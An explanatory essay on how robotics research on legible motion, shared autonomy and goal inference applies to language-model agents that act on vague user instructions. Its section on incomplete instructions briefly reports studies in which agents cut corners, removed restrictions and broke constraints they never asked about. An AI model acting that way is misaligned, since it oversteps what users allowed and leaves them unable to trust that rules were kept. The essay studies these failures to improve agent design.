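# What language-model agents can learn from legible motion and shared autonomy in robotics

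## Robots that share control and software that acts for a user

Legible motion and shared autonomy are two areas of research in human–robot interaction. Researchers on legible motion look for ways a robot can move so that a person nearby can tell early what it is about to do. Researchers on shared autonomy design systems in which a person and a machine share control of a task. Both groups began with physical machines, mostly robot arms, and ran many of their founding experiments between 2012 and 2018.

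The same problems now come up with software agents, which are language models (the type of AI system behind chatbots) that carry out tasks for a user by calling tools, running code or operating a browser. The agent has to infer what its user wants from little evidence, and the user has to predict what the agent will do. It is not obvious how much the robotics research helps here, because a software agent, unlike a robot arm, does not move through a room in front of its user.

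### Two cups on a table

A simple example illustrates the main terms. A robot arm stands at a table within reach of a mug on the left and a glass on the right, and a person sits next to the arm.

*Legibility* is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the goal from the start of the behaviour. If the arm swings well to the left as soon as it starts, the person knows within a few centimetres that it is going for the mug. *Predictability* is how well the behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Someone who has just asked for the mug expects the hand to travel straight to it, much as a human hand would.

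Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that exaggerated motion can make a robot's goal clearer while departing further from what people expect. The wide swing to the left helps a stranger who walks in halfway through, but it looks a bit odd to the person who asked for the mug. An arm can also make it obvious which cup it is reaching for and then jerk or change course on the way. An onlooker may also need to know what the arm will do with the cup. In an example from the same paper, an assistive arm holding a cup gives no sign of whether it will hand the cup over or set it down.

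In *shared autonomy*, user input and machine assistance together determine how the user's goal is reached. For example, a user pushes a joystick roughly left, and a robot arm's software corrects the aim so that the fingers close on a mug's handle. Any such system needs *arbitration*, the rule that sets how much control the user and the machine each have at a given moment. The software might add almost nothing while the joystick points between the mug and another cup, then do most of the steering once the user clearly pushes towards the mug. One common rule, policy blending, takes a weighted average of the user's and the machine's commands.

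Control can be divided between a person and software in any proportion, from fully manual to fully automatic. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) deals with the feller-buncher, a forestry machine with a large hydraulic arm that cuts and gathers trees. Operators of such heavy machines can need years to become skilled, and training the software by trial and error in the field is too dangerous. Keeping a person involved therefore partly makes up for what the software has not learned.

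A *handoff* is the transfer of control between a person and a machine during a task. For example, a robot arm might stop a few centimetres above a glass so that the user can finish the grasp with a joystick.

The last term, *trust calibration*, is the match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is on the task at hand. If the arm never fails with the mug but drops one glass in five, a user with well-calibrated trust looks away while it fetches the mug and keeps a hand near the stop button when it reaches for the glass. Pagliarani and colleagues separate trust, which belongs to the person and shifts with experience and context, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the machine in a particular setting. A friendly-looking arm may win more trust before it has picked up anything, without being any more reliable.

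### From the seabed to the wheelchair

Much of this vocabulary comes from efforts to let people handle objects in places they cannot go. In a survey of the field, Sheridan (1989) described teleoperation as extending a person's sensing and handling through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators, the motors and grippers that do the physical work. Early versions had no computer. Around 1945 Goertz, an engineer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, developed mechanical arms that used a linkage to copy the operator's movements at the far end.

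By the 1970s engineers were writing about supervisory control, in which a computer-controlled machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it, steps in now and then, or reprograms it. An operator using a system under development at MIT late in that decade could record the steps for taking a nut off a bolt and dropping it in a box, store them under a single button, and watch the arm do the job. The operator could take back control by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, but the takeover was awkward because the stick and the arm were no longer in matching positions.

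The engineers of that period also distinguished two ways of dividing work between a person and a computer. They share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they trade control when one hands the whole task to the other. The person and the robot share control in the joystick and mug example. Most use of software agents looks more like trading.

Undersea research also produced the best-known scale of how people and computers divide work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators for search, recovery and handling tasks, with particular attention to the degree of automation. At the first of their ten "levels of automation", the person does everything except the final execution. At higher levels, the computer offers options, then recommends one. At the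 fifth level, it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it, and at the seventh, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the tenth, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

Many later scales follow the same idea, including the six levels the car industry uses for automated driving. Their weakness is that they rate a whole job with a single number. For example, the operator of an undersea vehicle might let it search for a wreck unsupervised but still want to approve every cut it makes in a cable.

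Sheridan's survey covered uses from space and nuclear power to surgery and firefighting, as well as aids for disabled people, which became an important setting for shared autonomy. A person with little hand movement may control a wheelchair-mounted arm through a joystick that moves in two or three directions, while the arm has six or more joints and a gripper. Controlling all of them manually is slow and tiring. Software that can guess which cup the user wants can take over the precise movements while leaving the choice of cup to the user.

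### How a software agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, developers combine it with a second program called a scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, describes the scaffold as giving the model tools and managing the interaction loop. In this loop, the model reads, decides, and calls a tool.

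Suppose a user has finished a project named Alder, and its folder holds the final documents and many old drafts. The user types "tidy the Alder folder". The scaffold passes this sentence to the model along with a list of tools, which might include commands to list, open, move and delete files. The model outputs a request to list the folder's contents. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file names to the text. The model then outputs a request to open two documents to check which is newer. The scaffold opens them and adds their contents. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user instead of another request, or until the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text length.

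The agent eventually has to do something about the old drafts, and the instruction has at least two reasonable readings. The user may want the drafts archived, where they are out of the way but still available, or may want them deleted. Like the two cups, these are *candidate goals*, the things the user might be trying to achieve.

The basic loop doesn't require an agent to pause between deciding to delete a file and deleting it. Whether it pauses depends on how developers and users have set it up, and Sheridan and Verplank's middle levels describe the options fairly well. An agent at the fifth level shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. An agent at the sixth might say that it will delete 14 drafts in ten minutes unless the user objects. An agent at the seventh deletes the drafts and then tells the user in its closing message.

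The longer the tasks an agent can complete, the more it can do between a user's glances at the screen. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an agent completes about half the time. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model that METR added to its list in August 2025, the time horizon was around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

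Hours on this scale measure how long a task would take a person. METR warns against reading them as the time an agent can run alone, and reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If an agent were four times faster, it would finish a 24-hour task in six hours. A user could start it in the morning, spend the day in meetings, and come back to finished work that reflects many decisions the agent made.

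The 50% success rate that METR uses to define a time horizon is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to that model's time horizon, the agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could tell these groups apart would know which ones to supervise closely. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear instructions and results that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. "Tidy the Alder folder" would take a person perhaps twenty minutes, but the difficulty is in interpreting the instruction, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

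### Where the arm and the agent differ

Whether a robot finding transfers to software depends mostly on six differences. The middle columns describe typical cases, all of which have exceptions.

| | Robot arm and two cups | Software agent and the Alder folder | Consequence for transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the action | Continuous movement | Separate actions, each complete almost at once | A deletion has no first half to watch, so early signs of the goal must come from earlier actions or from words |
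| Place | The same room as the user | Out of the user's sight | The user knows only what the agent or its software displays |
| Candidate goals | A few, all known in advance | An open set: archive, delete, rename, merge, or something nobody listed | Methods that assign a probability to each goal first need a list of goals |
| User input | Many joystick readings a second | One written instruction, perhaps a later reply | A wrong guess can last, because no steady stream of input corrects it |
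| Reversal | The arm can usually stop and draw back | Moving a file is easy to undo; permanent deletion or a sent email is not | The cost of a wrong guess varies sharply from one action to the next |
| Duration | Seconds | Minutes to hours | Constant watching is unrealistic, and a handoff may reach a user who has been busy with something else |

Some of these differences favour the software agent. A joystick reading carries very little information, whereas the four words "archive the old drafts" would have made the user's intent clear before the agent opened any files. An agent can also ask a question in plain language, which is hard for a robot arm, and its software can keep an exact record of every step. The difference in the reversal row depends partly on how the tools are designed. If the delete tool moves files to a recycling bin and keeps them for 30 days, the user can recover any drafts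 the agent deleted by mistake during that time.

Some robots also fall outside the second column. Pagliarani and colleagues count more than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners that have worked in private homes, presumably often with nobody in the room. The undersea operator of the 1970s gave a machine a string of commands and followed its progress through a camera when the water was clear enough. In those respects, the older work on supervisory control resembles the software agent's situation more closely than the joystick experiments do.

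The difference in the form of the action probably causes the most trouble for legibility. An arm reaching for the mug moves away from the glass early on, and a designer can exaggerate that movement. But whether an agent is going to archive the Alder drafts or delete them, it may begin the same way, by listing the files, opening a few, comparing the dates and picking out the old versions. A user who watched all of these steps still wouldn't know which the agent was going to do, and the next step could be the deletion.

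## Working out what the user wants

An agent told to tidy a folder has to work out whether the user wants the drafts archived or deleted. The same uncertainty about the user's goal arises each time someone starts to move a robot arm with a joystick. Roboticists typically handle it with a standard method called goal inference, in which software estimates the probability of each candidate goal from the user's actions.

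### A probability for each cup

The software begins with a list of candidate goals, in this case the mug on the left and the glass on the right, and usually gives them equal probabilities. It also needs a model of how a person would steer towards each one. Nobody steers perfectly, so most systems treat the user as *noisily rational*, which means that the user mostly makes good moves and sometimes makes poor ones. The probability of an input falls exponentially as its cost rises:

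P(input | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost measures how badly an input serves the goal. In a simple system, it might be the angle between the user's push on the joystick and the straight line from the robot's hand to the cup. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely the user's predicted inputs follow the best route.

After each input, the software applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each goal by the probability that someone with that goal would give that input, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose each push on the joystick is twice as likely from someone who wants the mug as from someone who wants the glass. The mug and the glass each start at 50%. After one push, the odds are two to one and the mug is at 67%. After another, they are four to one and the mug is at 80%.

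A higher β gives each push more weight. If β doubles, each push becomes four times as likely under the mug as under the glass, and a single push raises the mug's probability from 50% to 80%. If β is zero, every input is equally likely under every goal, so the estimate never changes. Setting β too high is risky with a user whose hand shakes, because the software will treat a tremor as a choice of cup.

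A real robot arm needs a better measure of cost than the angle of the user's push, because a push away from the goal may be the start of a sensible detour. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, score an input by its own cost plus the cost of the rest of the journey. To turn that score into a probability, they compare the input with everything else the user might have done, along every possible path. They work backwards from each goal so that they don't have to list the paths.

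Users also change their minds. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, assumed a 10% chance at every step that the user had switched goals. In the two-cup example, the second push then raises the probability of the mug to 78% instead of 80%, and further pushes never raise it much above 90%. But the software recovers quickly when the user does switch, because two pushes towards the glass are enough to bring the mug back below 50%. Without the allowance, a user who had pushed ten times towards the mug would need ten pushes towards the glass to make the odds even.

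Jain and Argall tested this with 12 people who had never operated a robot arm. The participants used a joystick to fetch objects, pour and put things in a dish rack, and on some trials they switched goals halfway. An older method that assumed a single goal throughout worked well when people kept to their goal, but after a switch it often gave a high probability to the wrong object. Participants also watched recorded movements replayed on the arm and named the object they thought it was heading for. The software was right more of the time than they were, partly because people tended to say they weren't sure. That caution can be useful, because helping someone towards the wrong object can be worse than not helping.

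Researchers still use the same formula. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), a model calibrated on 1,968 cursor movements picked the right goal 74.6% of the time when the cursor had covered a quarter of its path, 91.2% at halfway and 98.7% at three quarters. About one in four guesses at the quarter mark was wrong, even with a fixed list of goals and a steady stream of inputs.

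### When a machine counts its own help as evidence

Many earlier systems inferred the user's goal from where the robot arm started and where it was now, ignoring the inputs in between. This works when the user does all the steering. Javdani and colleagues point out that once the software helps steer, this method creates a feedback loop that raises the robot's confidence in whatever goal it already rated likely.

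In the two-cup example, the user has pushed left twice, and the software puts the probability that they want the mug at 80%. It then moves the arm two steps towards the mug by itself. If it counts those steps as the user's, the odds double twice more, from 4:1 to 16:1, and the probability rises to 94%, even though the user may have let go of the joystick or been about to correct a mistake.

Javdani and colleagues prevent this by multiplying only the probabilities of the user's inputs, each calculated from the arm's position at that moment. The arm's own movements change its position but don't count as evidence of what the user wants. Jain and Argall's software does treat the arm's distance from each object as evidence, so assistance that brings the arm nearer to the mug also raises the mug's probability. Their participants finished tasks sooner when the software used their joystick inputs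 as well as the distance, as one would expect if the inputs helped correct wrong estimates.

A software agent can make the same mistake with text. Suppose it reads "tidy the Alder folder", judges it somewhat more likely that the user wants outdated drafts deleted, and writes "user wants outdated drafts deleted" in its notes. Forty steps later, the agent rereads the accumulated text to decide what to do next and finds this note beside the user's request. If the scaffold has shortened the text to save space, the note may have replaced the request altogether. If the agent then treats the note as something the user said, it becomes more certain without the user having told it anything new.

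The remedy from robotics applies fairly directly to agents. A scaffold can keep the user's words in full, label which text came from the user and which from the model, and have the agent check any deletion against the user's words. It is less clear how often agents make this mistake, but one could find out by planting a slightly wrong summary in an agent's notes and seeing whether the agent goes back to the original request.

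### Users who adapt to the machine

A user's inputs can still be hard to interpret, even when the system counts nothing else. People differ in how well they can steer, and they steer differently once they notice that the machine is helping.

Jain and Argall used one value of β for all 12 participants. In his dissertation, *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (2019), Jain fitted β to each person from a short training task. He recruited 24 people without motor impairments and six who had a spinal cord injury, muscular dystrophy or cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a joystick and half used a sip-and-puff device, which the user controls by breathing into or out of a tube. Predictions were significantly better with a person's own β than with values fitted to other people.

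For the participants with impairments, a sip-and-puff device often revealed more about the goal than a joystick did, perhaps because limited hand movement or tremor made their joystick signals noisy. This surprised Jain, because a joystick can signal three directions of movement at once and a sip-and-puff device only one. With only three such participants on each device, the result is a hint at most, but it suggests that a richer input channel doesn't help if the person can't use it precisely.

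Most methods for inferring goals also assume that people steer as they would without help. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption in two experiments. In the first, 24 people moved a fast, twitchy spiked ball around a screen to pop bubbles. They played once with full control, once with their commands averaged equally with the software's, and once with their key presses only updating the software's estimate of which bubble they wanted.

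Players popped more bubbles the more help they had, and they also changed how they played. With the averaged commands, many stopped aiming precisely and steered towards clusters of bubbles, leaving the fine movements to the software. In the mode with the most help, ten of the 24 players described pressing keys more or less at random, and eight described giving very little input. The software still treated each key press as evidence about the player's target. Treating random presses this way did no harm in a game where every bubble was worth the same, but it would matter a good deal to someone who wanted the mug and not the glass.

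The other experiment made the assistance work against the user. Aronson and Short set up a robot arm in a public walkway and invited passers-by to pick up one of two cups filled with sweets. The software pulled the arm towards three points around the edge of the workspace, none of them at a cup. With the user's command and the software's weighted equally, the 30 participants grasped a cup in 42 of their first 120 attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight tries. Some looked for positions where the arm would hold steady above a cup before they lowered it. One participant began by moving the arm around to see how it responded. Goal inference would have wrongly classified those movements as a series of changing goals.

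The tasks were simple, and some participants had watched others play first. The cup task was never run without the misleading help, so the study can't show how much that help hindered people. It does show that users can learn to work around a machine that has inferred the wrong goal. A designer who sees only that users eventually succeed could easily miss that the goal inference is failing.

If people adapt anyway, a designer might encourage them to adapt in a useful way. Lee's *Legibility of User Input in Assistive Teleoperation* proposes training users to give clearer input by showing them a ring whose size reflects the software's confidence in its guess. A user could then learn to steer well clear of the glass when reaching for the mug. The paper offers only preliminary data. People who instruct software agents already adapt in a similar way when they add "don't delete anything" after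 a bad experience.

### From a stream of inputs to one sentence

A software agent usually has one sentence to go on instead of a stream of inputs, but it can sometimes find more evidence in its environment. If the Alder folder contains an "archive" subfolder of last year's drafts, the user probably archives old drafts.

A harder problem is that the user's goal may not be on the list. Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the listed goals, whatever the user is doing. If the user reaches for a spoon behind the two cups, and the software doesn't know about the spoon, it will still divide the probability between the mug and the glass, and may favor one of them. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) describes a way for a robot to notice this. The robot estimates how well each known goal explains the user's inputs, instead of fixing β in advance. If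 even the best goal explains them badly, the user probably wants something that isn't on the list.

Another approach is to have a language model write the list of options. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses one to plan for robots that receive ambiguous instructions, such as to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. In its method, KnowNo, the language model writes several possible next steps, and the software adds an option for "none of these". The model then scores each option, and the software discards those below a threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

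The threshold comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. The researchers run the model on example scenarios with known right answers and record the score it gives each right answer. To be correct 85% of the time, they choose a threshold that about 85% of those scores reach. On new scenarios of the same kind, the options that reach the threshold will include the right one at least 85% of the time on average, even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. A poor model keeps more options and so asks more often. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) reduced unnecessary questions by letting the model look up worked examples of reasoning about similar ambiguities.

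The main obstacle to using this method for a general software agent is that it needs examples of the same kind as the new task. A kitchen robot's designers can collect a few hundred kitchen scenarios, but an agent that tidies a folder in the morning and books flights in the afternoon has no obvious set of examples to represent its next task.

A software agent can also ask the user. Roboticists have tended to avoid questions. Javdani and colleagues expected users to find being treated as a source of answers frustrating, and Jain and Argall worried about the mental effort. But an answer can be much stronger evidence than a joystick push. Suppose an agent asks "archive or delete?" and users who want the drafts archived are 99 times as likely to say "archive" as users who want them deleted. If the agent started out thinking both goals equally likely, that one answer raises the probability of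 "archive" to 99%. If each joystick push doubled the odds, it would take seven pushes to get there. Whether the gain is worth the interruption depends on the task.

### How agents handle incomplete instructions

Experiments from 2026 suggest that agents rarely ask for clarification unless something prompts them to. The largest, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version was complete, and in the others the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files were off limits) were either ambiguous or missing. Each of five models ran in each of four scaffolds three times per version, for 20,160 runs in all.

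| What was wrong with the instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if every question had brought a full answer (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
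| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An unclear goal mostly stopped agents from finishing. Missing constraints did not slow them down, but every run that finished without them broke a rule. In the Alder case, such an agent would tidy the folder but delete drafts that the user's lawyer had said to keep. The agents could have asked what was off limits but hardly ever did, which is a reason to mark them down even for breaking rules they never saw.

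When the instruction was incomplete, agents asked a question in roughly one run in ten in three of the four scaffolds, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth, NullClaw. The same five models ran in all four, so how often an agent asks seems to depend in good part on the program around the model, which a developer can change without training anything.

The last column of the table is an estimate, because nobody answered the agents' questions. For each run in which an agent asked something, Huang and colleagues substituted the average result of the same model and scaffold on the complete version of the task. This generously assumes that the user's reply would have filled every gap. Even so, questions would have barely helped with missing constraints, because agents so rarely asked about them.

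Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. In 176 of 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing the answer, the final version included information missing from the first. The missing information was most often the scope, such as a period or a population (45% of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%).

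Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions and gave the questions to three agents. Removing the scope or a technical term usually made the reports fit the original question noticeably worse. The citations supported the reports' claims just as well as before, so a user would have little reason to suspect that a report answered a different question. Most of the time the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

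Stating an assumption gives the user something to object to, but in three of four conditions, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed no gaps. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the assumptions themselves. The agents also drew their search terms less from the user's question and more from words that weren't in the question, earlier searches, or the retrieved documents. With less information from the user, they apparently filled in the goal from what they had learned in training.

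*LHAW* (2026) studied long tasks with information taken out and reports that some agents cut corners, removed restrictions or became frustrated with the user. It concludes that current agents have no robust way to recognise that information is missing.

### Whether the answers help

Agents do much better when their instructions require them to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could ask a simulated client, another language model that knew the full requirements, as many questions as it liked. It then had to build the software without further help, and passed only if the result met every acceptance test.

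Li and colleagues ran two of the smaller models under three conditions. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks when it could not ask questions, 49% when it could, and 75% when it had the full requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions therefore closed between half and two thirds of the gap between working from the incomplete request and working from the full requirements. Of all nine models tested with questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%. Together with Huang and colleagues' results, this suggests that agents are better at using answers than at realising they need them, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. A simulated client is also more patient and better informed than most real ones.

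*Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 underspecified software tasks, found that agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. The extra questions brought in irrelevant or unusable information, which offset whatever else the agents learned. They also took up the user's time.

Developers can train agents to ask clarifying questions, but a high rate of asking doesn't show good judgement. An agent that questioned every instruction would catch all the vague ones but would also question all the clear ones needlessly. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports two figures for its trained agent, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in overall accuracy.

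When an agent asks its questions probably matters too. In the Upwork conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks, 69% of the requirements that clients left out of their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks early can settle most of these before it builds anything on a wrong guess.

An agent can also get a requirement wrong after the user has explained it. Li and colleagues questioned agents about hidden requirements that a simulated client had fully explained, and the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% of them wrong, depending on the model. One way to catch such errors is for the agent to summarize the request in its own words and show the summary to the user. The user's reply is then evidence of what they want, which the summary alone is not.

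## Dividing control between a user and a robot

Even when a robot can estimate what the user wants, its designers must decide how much of the work it should do. If a robot arm's software estimates an 80% chance that the user wants the mug, the arm could grasp it, drift gently toward it, or wait for another push on the joystick. Roboticists have tested such options on people for well over a decade. People often don't prefer the fastest option, and the results depend a good deal on how the software combines its own commands with the user's.

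### A weighted average of two commands

Policy blending combines them with a simple formula:

action = (1 − α) × user command + α × robot command

The weight α runs from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot steers alone. Suppose the user pushes the joystick to move the hand left at 10 cm per second, but the software wrongly predicts that the user wants the glass and would move the hand right at the same speed. If α is 0.3, the hand moves left at 4 cm per second. At 0.5 it stays still, and at 0.7 it moves right at 4 cm per second. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) puts blending at the most fluid end of a range of ways to divide control, because both commands affect the motion continuously.

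Choosing α is the hard part. Most systems raise it as the robot becomes more confident in its guess. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), three numbers can describe most of these rules: the confidence below which the robot gives no help, the confidence at which its help stops growing, and the most help it ever gives. A timid rule sets that maximum below 1, so the user always keeps some control. An aggressive rule gives the robot full control as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

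Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, compared a timid rule and an aggressive one in a study of eight students. The students steered a robot called HERB by moving their arms in front of a tracking camera, and each had to grasp the farther of two objects. Some positions were easy to reach and others hard. The robot headed for the correct object on half the tasks. On the other half, it headed for whichever object was nearer to the student's arm position, which at first was the wrong one.

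The robot's confidence depended only on distance:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the object the robot has guessed, and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, a hand 10 cm from the glass gives a confidence of 75%, whether or not the user wants the glass. If the robot starts towards the wrong object, its confidence can therefore rise as the user's arm passes near that object.

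Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong guess added 30.1 seconds, and a hard position added 22.9 seconds. When the task was hard and the guess was right, every student was faster with the aggressive rule and preferred it. When the guess was wrong, the timid rule did better on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks with a right guess, the two rules took about the same time and opinions were split. Some students preferred the timid rule because they felt more in control.

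Over all the tasks, the aggressive rule was 19.4 seconds slower. That figure is a poor guide to real use, because the experimenters had made the robot guess wrong half the time. A robot that guessed wrong once in 20 tries might do better with the aggressive rule, at least on hard tasks. But judging by the students' comments, errors also seem to do harm that lasts beyond the task. After seeing the robot guess wrong, the students no longer trusted the aggressive mode, and they couldn't tell from the arm's motion whether it was right this time.

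### Helping before the goal is clear

Both rules hold back until the software is fairly sure of one goal. This wastes time when some movements would help whatever the user wanted. The method that Javdani and colleagues introduced in 2015, hindsight optimisation, looks for those movements. For each action the robot could take next, the software works out what the rest of the journey would cost for every candidate goal, and weights each cost by the probability of that goal:

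expected cost of an action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost of the action and the rest of the journey to that goal

The robot then moves in the direction that lowers this total. Suppose the hand is 30 cm short of the line on which the two cups stand, with the mug 10 cm to the left of centre and the glass 10 cm to the right. If cost is simply distance, the next 10 cm of movement bring these savings:

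| Next 10 cm | Saved if the user wants the mug | Saved if the user wants the glass | Average, mug at 50% | Average, mug at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 9.3 cm | 9.3 cm | 9.3 cm | 9.3 cm |
| Directly towards the mug | 10.0 cm | 7.3 cm | 8.6 cm | 9.5 cm |

When the robot has no idea which cup the user wants, it can still go straight ahead and lose almost nothing. Once the probability that the user wants the mug reaches 80%, heading for the mug is slightly better than going straight. Blending would have given no help at the start, when the software rated no cup as more likely than the others. An agent tidying the Alder folder can also start with steps that are useful whichever goal the user has, such as listing the files.

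Planning properly under uncertainty is too slow for a moving arm, so the method takes the shortcut it is named after and calculates as if it will learn the user's true goal immediately after the next action. It therefore never moves the robot just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues considered this acceptable because a person holding a joystick constantly supplies new evidence. It would be a poor assumption for an agent with a single written instruction. The robot is also penalized for departing from the user's command, so in practice its movement is that command plus an adjustment of its own.

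Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system. They were faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). Yet they tended to prefer blending, although the preference was not statistically significant. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 no preference and 7 hindsight optimisation. One participant acknowledged being a little faster after some practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

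People who liked hindsight optimisation had often changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the work and adding small corrections. Those who preferred blending often resisted the robot's help, though they still finished sooner with hindsight optimisation.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) reported the same grasping data and added two experiments. In the first, 22 people without disabilities used a commercial assistive arm to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two kinds of movement at a time, and a button switched it to others. Participants tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully automatic mode that chose a bite without consulting them.

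This time people ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006), and they succeeded more often and finished faster with it. Blending was not significantly faster than direct control. It gave no help 69% of the time because it could not predict the goal with enough confidence. On average, it gave none for the first 29.4 seconds, while people using hindsight optimisation finished the whole job in an average of 18.5 seconds.

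The timing of the difficult part probably explains much of the reversal. In the grasping task, users could steer the arm near an object and leave the rotation of the hand to the software, which by then had identified the goal. In the feeding task, they had to press a button several times to turn the fork downwards before the software could identify which bite they wanted, so blending helped only after the tedious part was over. The participants also differed. All ten people in the grasping study were familiar with robots, while those in the feeding study came from the local community.

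People felt less in control with each step up from direct steering to full automation. On average they ranked direct control above the automatic mode, though the difference was not statistically significant, and one complained of not getting the marshmallow they wanted. When the camera had located a bite slightly wrongly and a user tried to correct the fork, hindsight optimisation kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place.

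In the other new experiment, 26 people tied ribbons around boxes while HERB stamped them, so the person and the robot worked separately on shared objects. With hindsight optimisation, the robot kept adjusting to the box the person seemed to be reaching for, and its hand never came within 8 cm of theirs. A comparison method committed to a box once the probability of its prediction passed 50%, and the hands were within 8 cm of each other for 0.44% of the time. However, the comparison method finished the job faster, in 60.6 seconds against 65.9. Participants' ratings depended on whether they had experienced one of these near-collisions, not on which method the robot used.

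### When two safe routes average to a crash

Blending has another weakness that better guessing would not fix. Suppose the software has correctly guessed that the user wants the mug, but a tall box stands directly in front of the robot's hand. The user steers 30 degrees to the left of the box, and the robot steers 30 degrees to the right. Either route would be safe, but with α at 0.5 the two commands average out and the hand goes straight into the box.

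Trautman (2015) proved in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that averaging gives the best compromise when the user and the robot each have one best route and every departure from it is worse. If either has two good routes with a bad one between them, averaging does not in general give the best compromise. Changing α doesn't fix this, because roughly equal weights cause the crash, a high α overrides a user whose route was safe, and a low α leaves the user without help.

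Trautman also objected that many systems count the user's input twice. They infer a goal from the user's commands, plan a route to that goal, and then average the route with the same commands. Nobody knows how to correct α for this double counting.

Trautman's alternative is for the software to consider several routes and choose the one that best fits both the obstacles and the user's input. Suppose the robot's planner gives the route to the right a weight of 70% and the route to the left 30%. The user then pushes left, and someone who wants to go left is four times as likely to do that as someone who wants to go right. The left route's weight becomes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 0.7 for the right. That is 63% of the total, so the robot goes left. A path through the box starts with a weight close to zero, so a moderate push in that direction won't make the robot choose it. Trautman ran no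 experiments, so this was an argument about what a good method should do.

Five years later, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used a computer search to find situations where shared autonomy fails, in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*. The search found the crash that Trautman had predicted. Blending drove the arm into an obstacle even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly, because the robot was heading for the other side. Hindsight optimisation avoided these collisions because it used the simulated user's input as evidence of the goal and let the robot choose the path.

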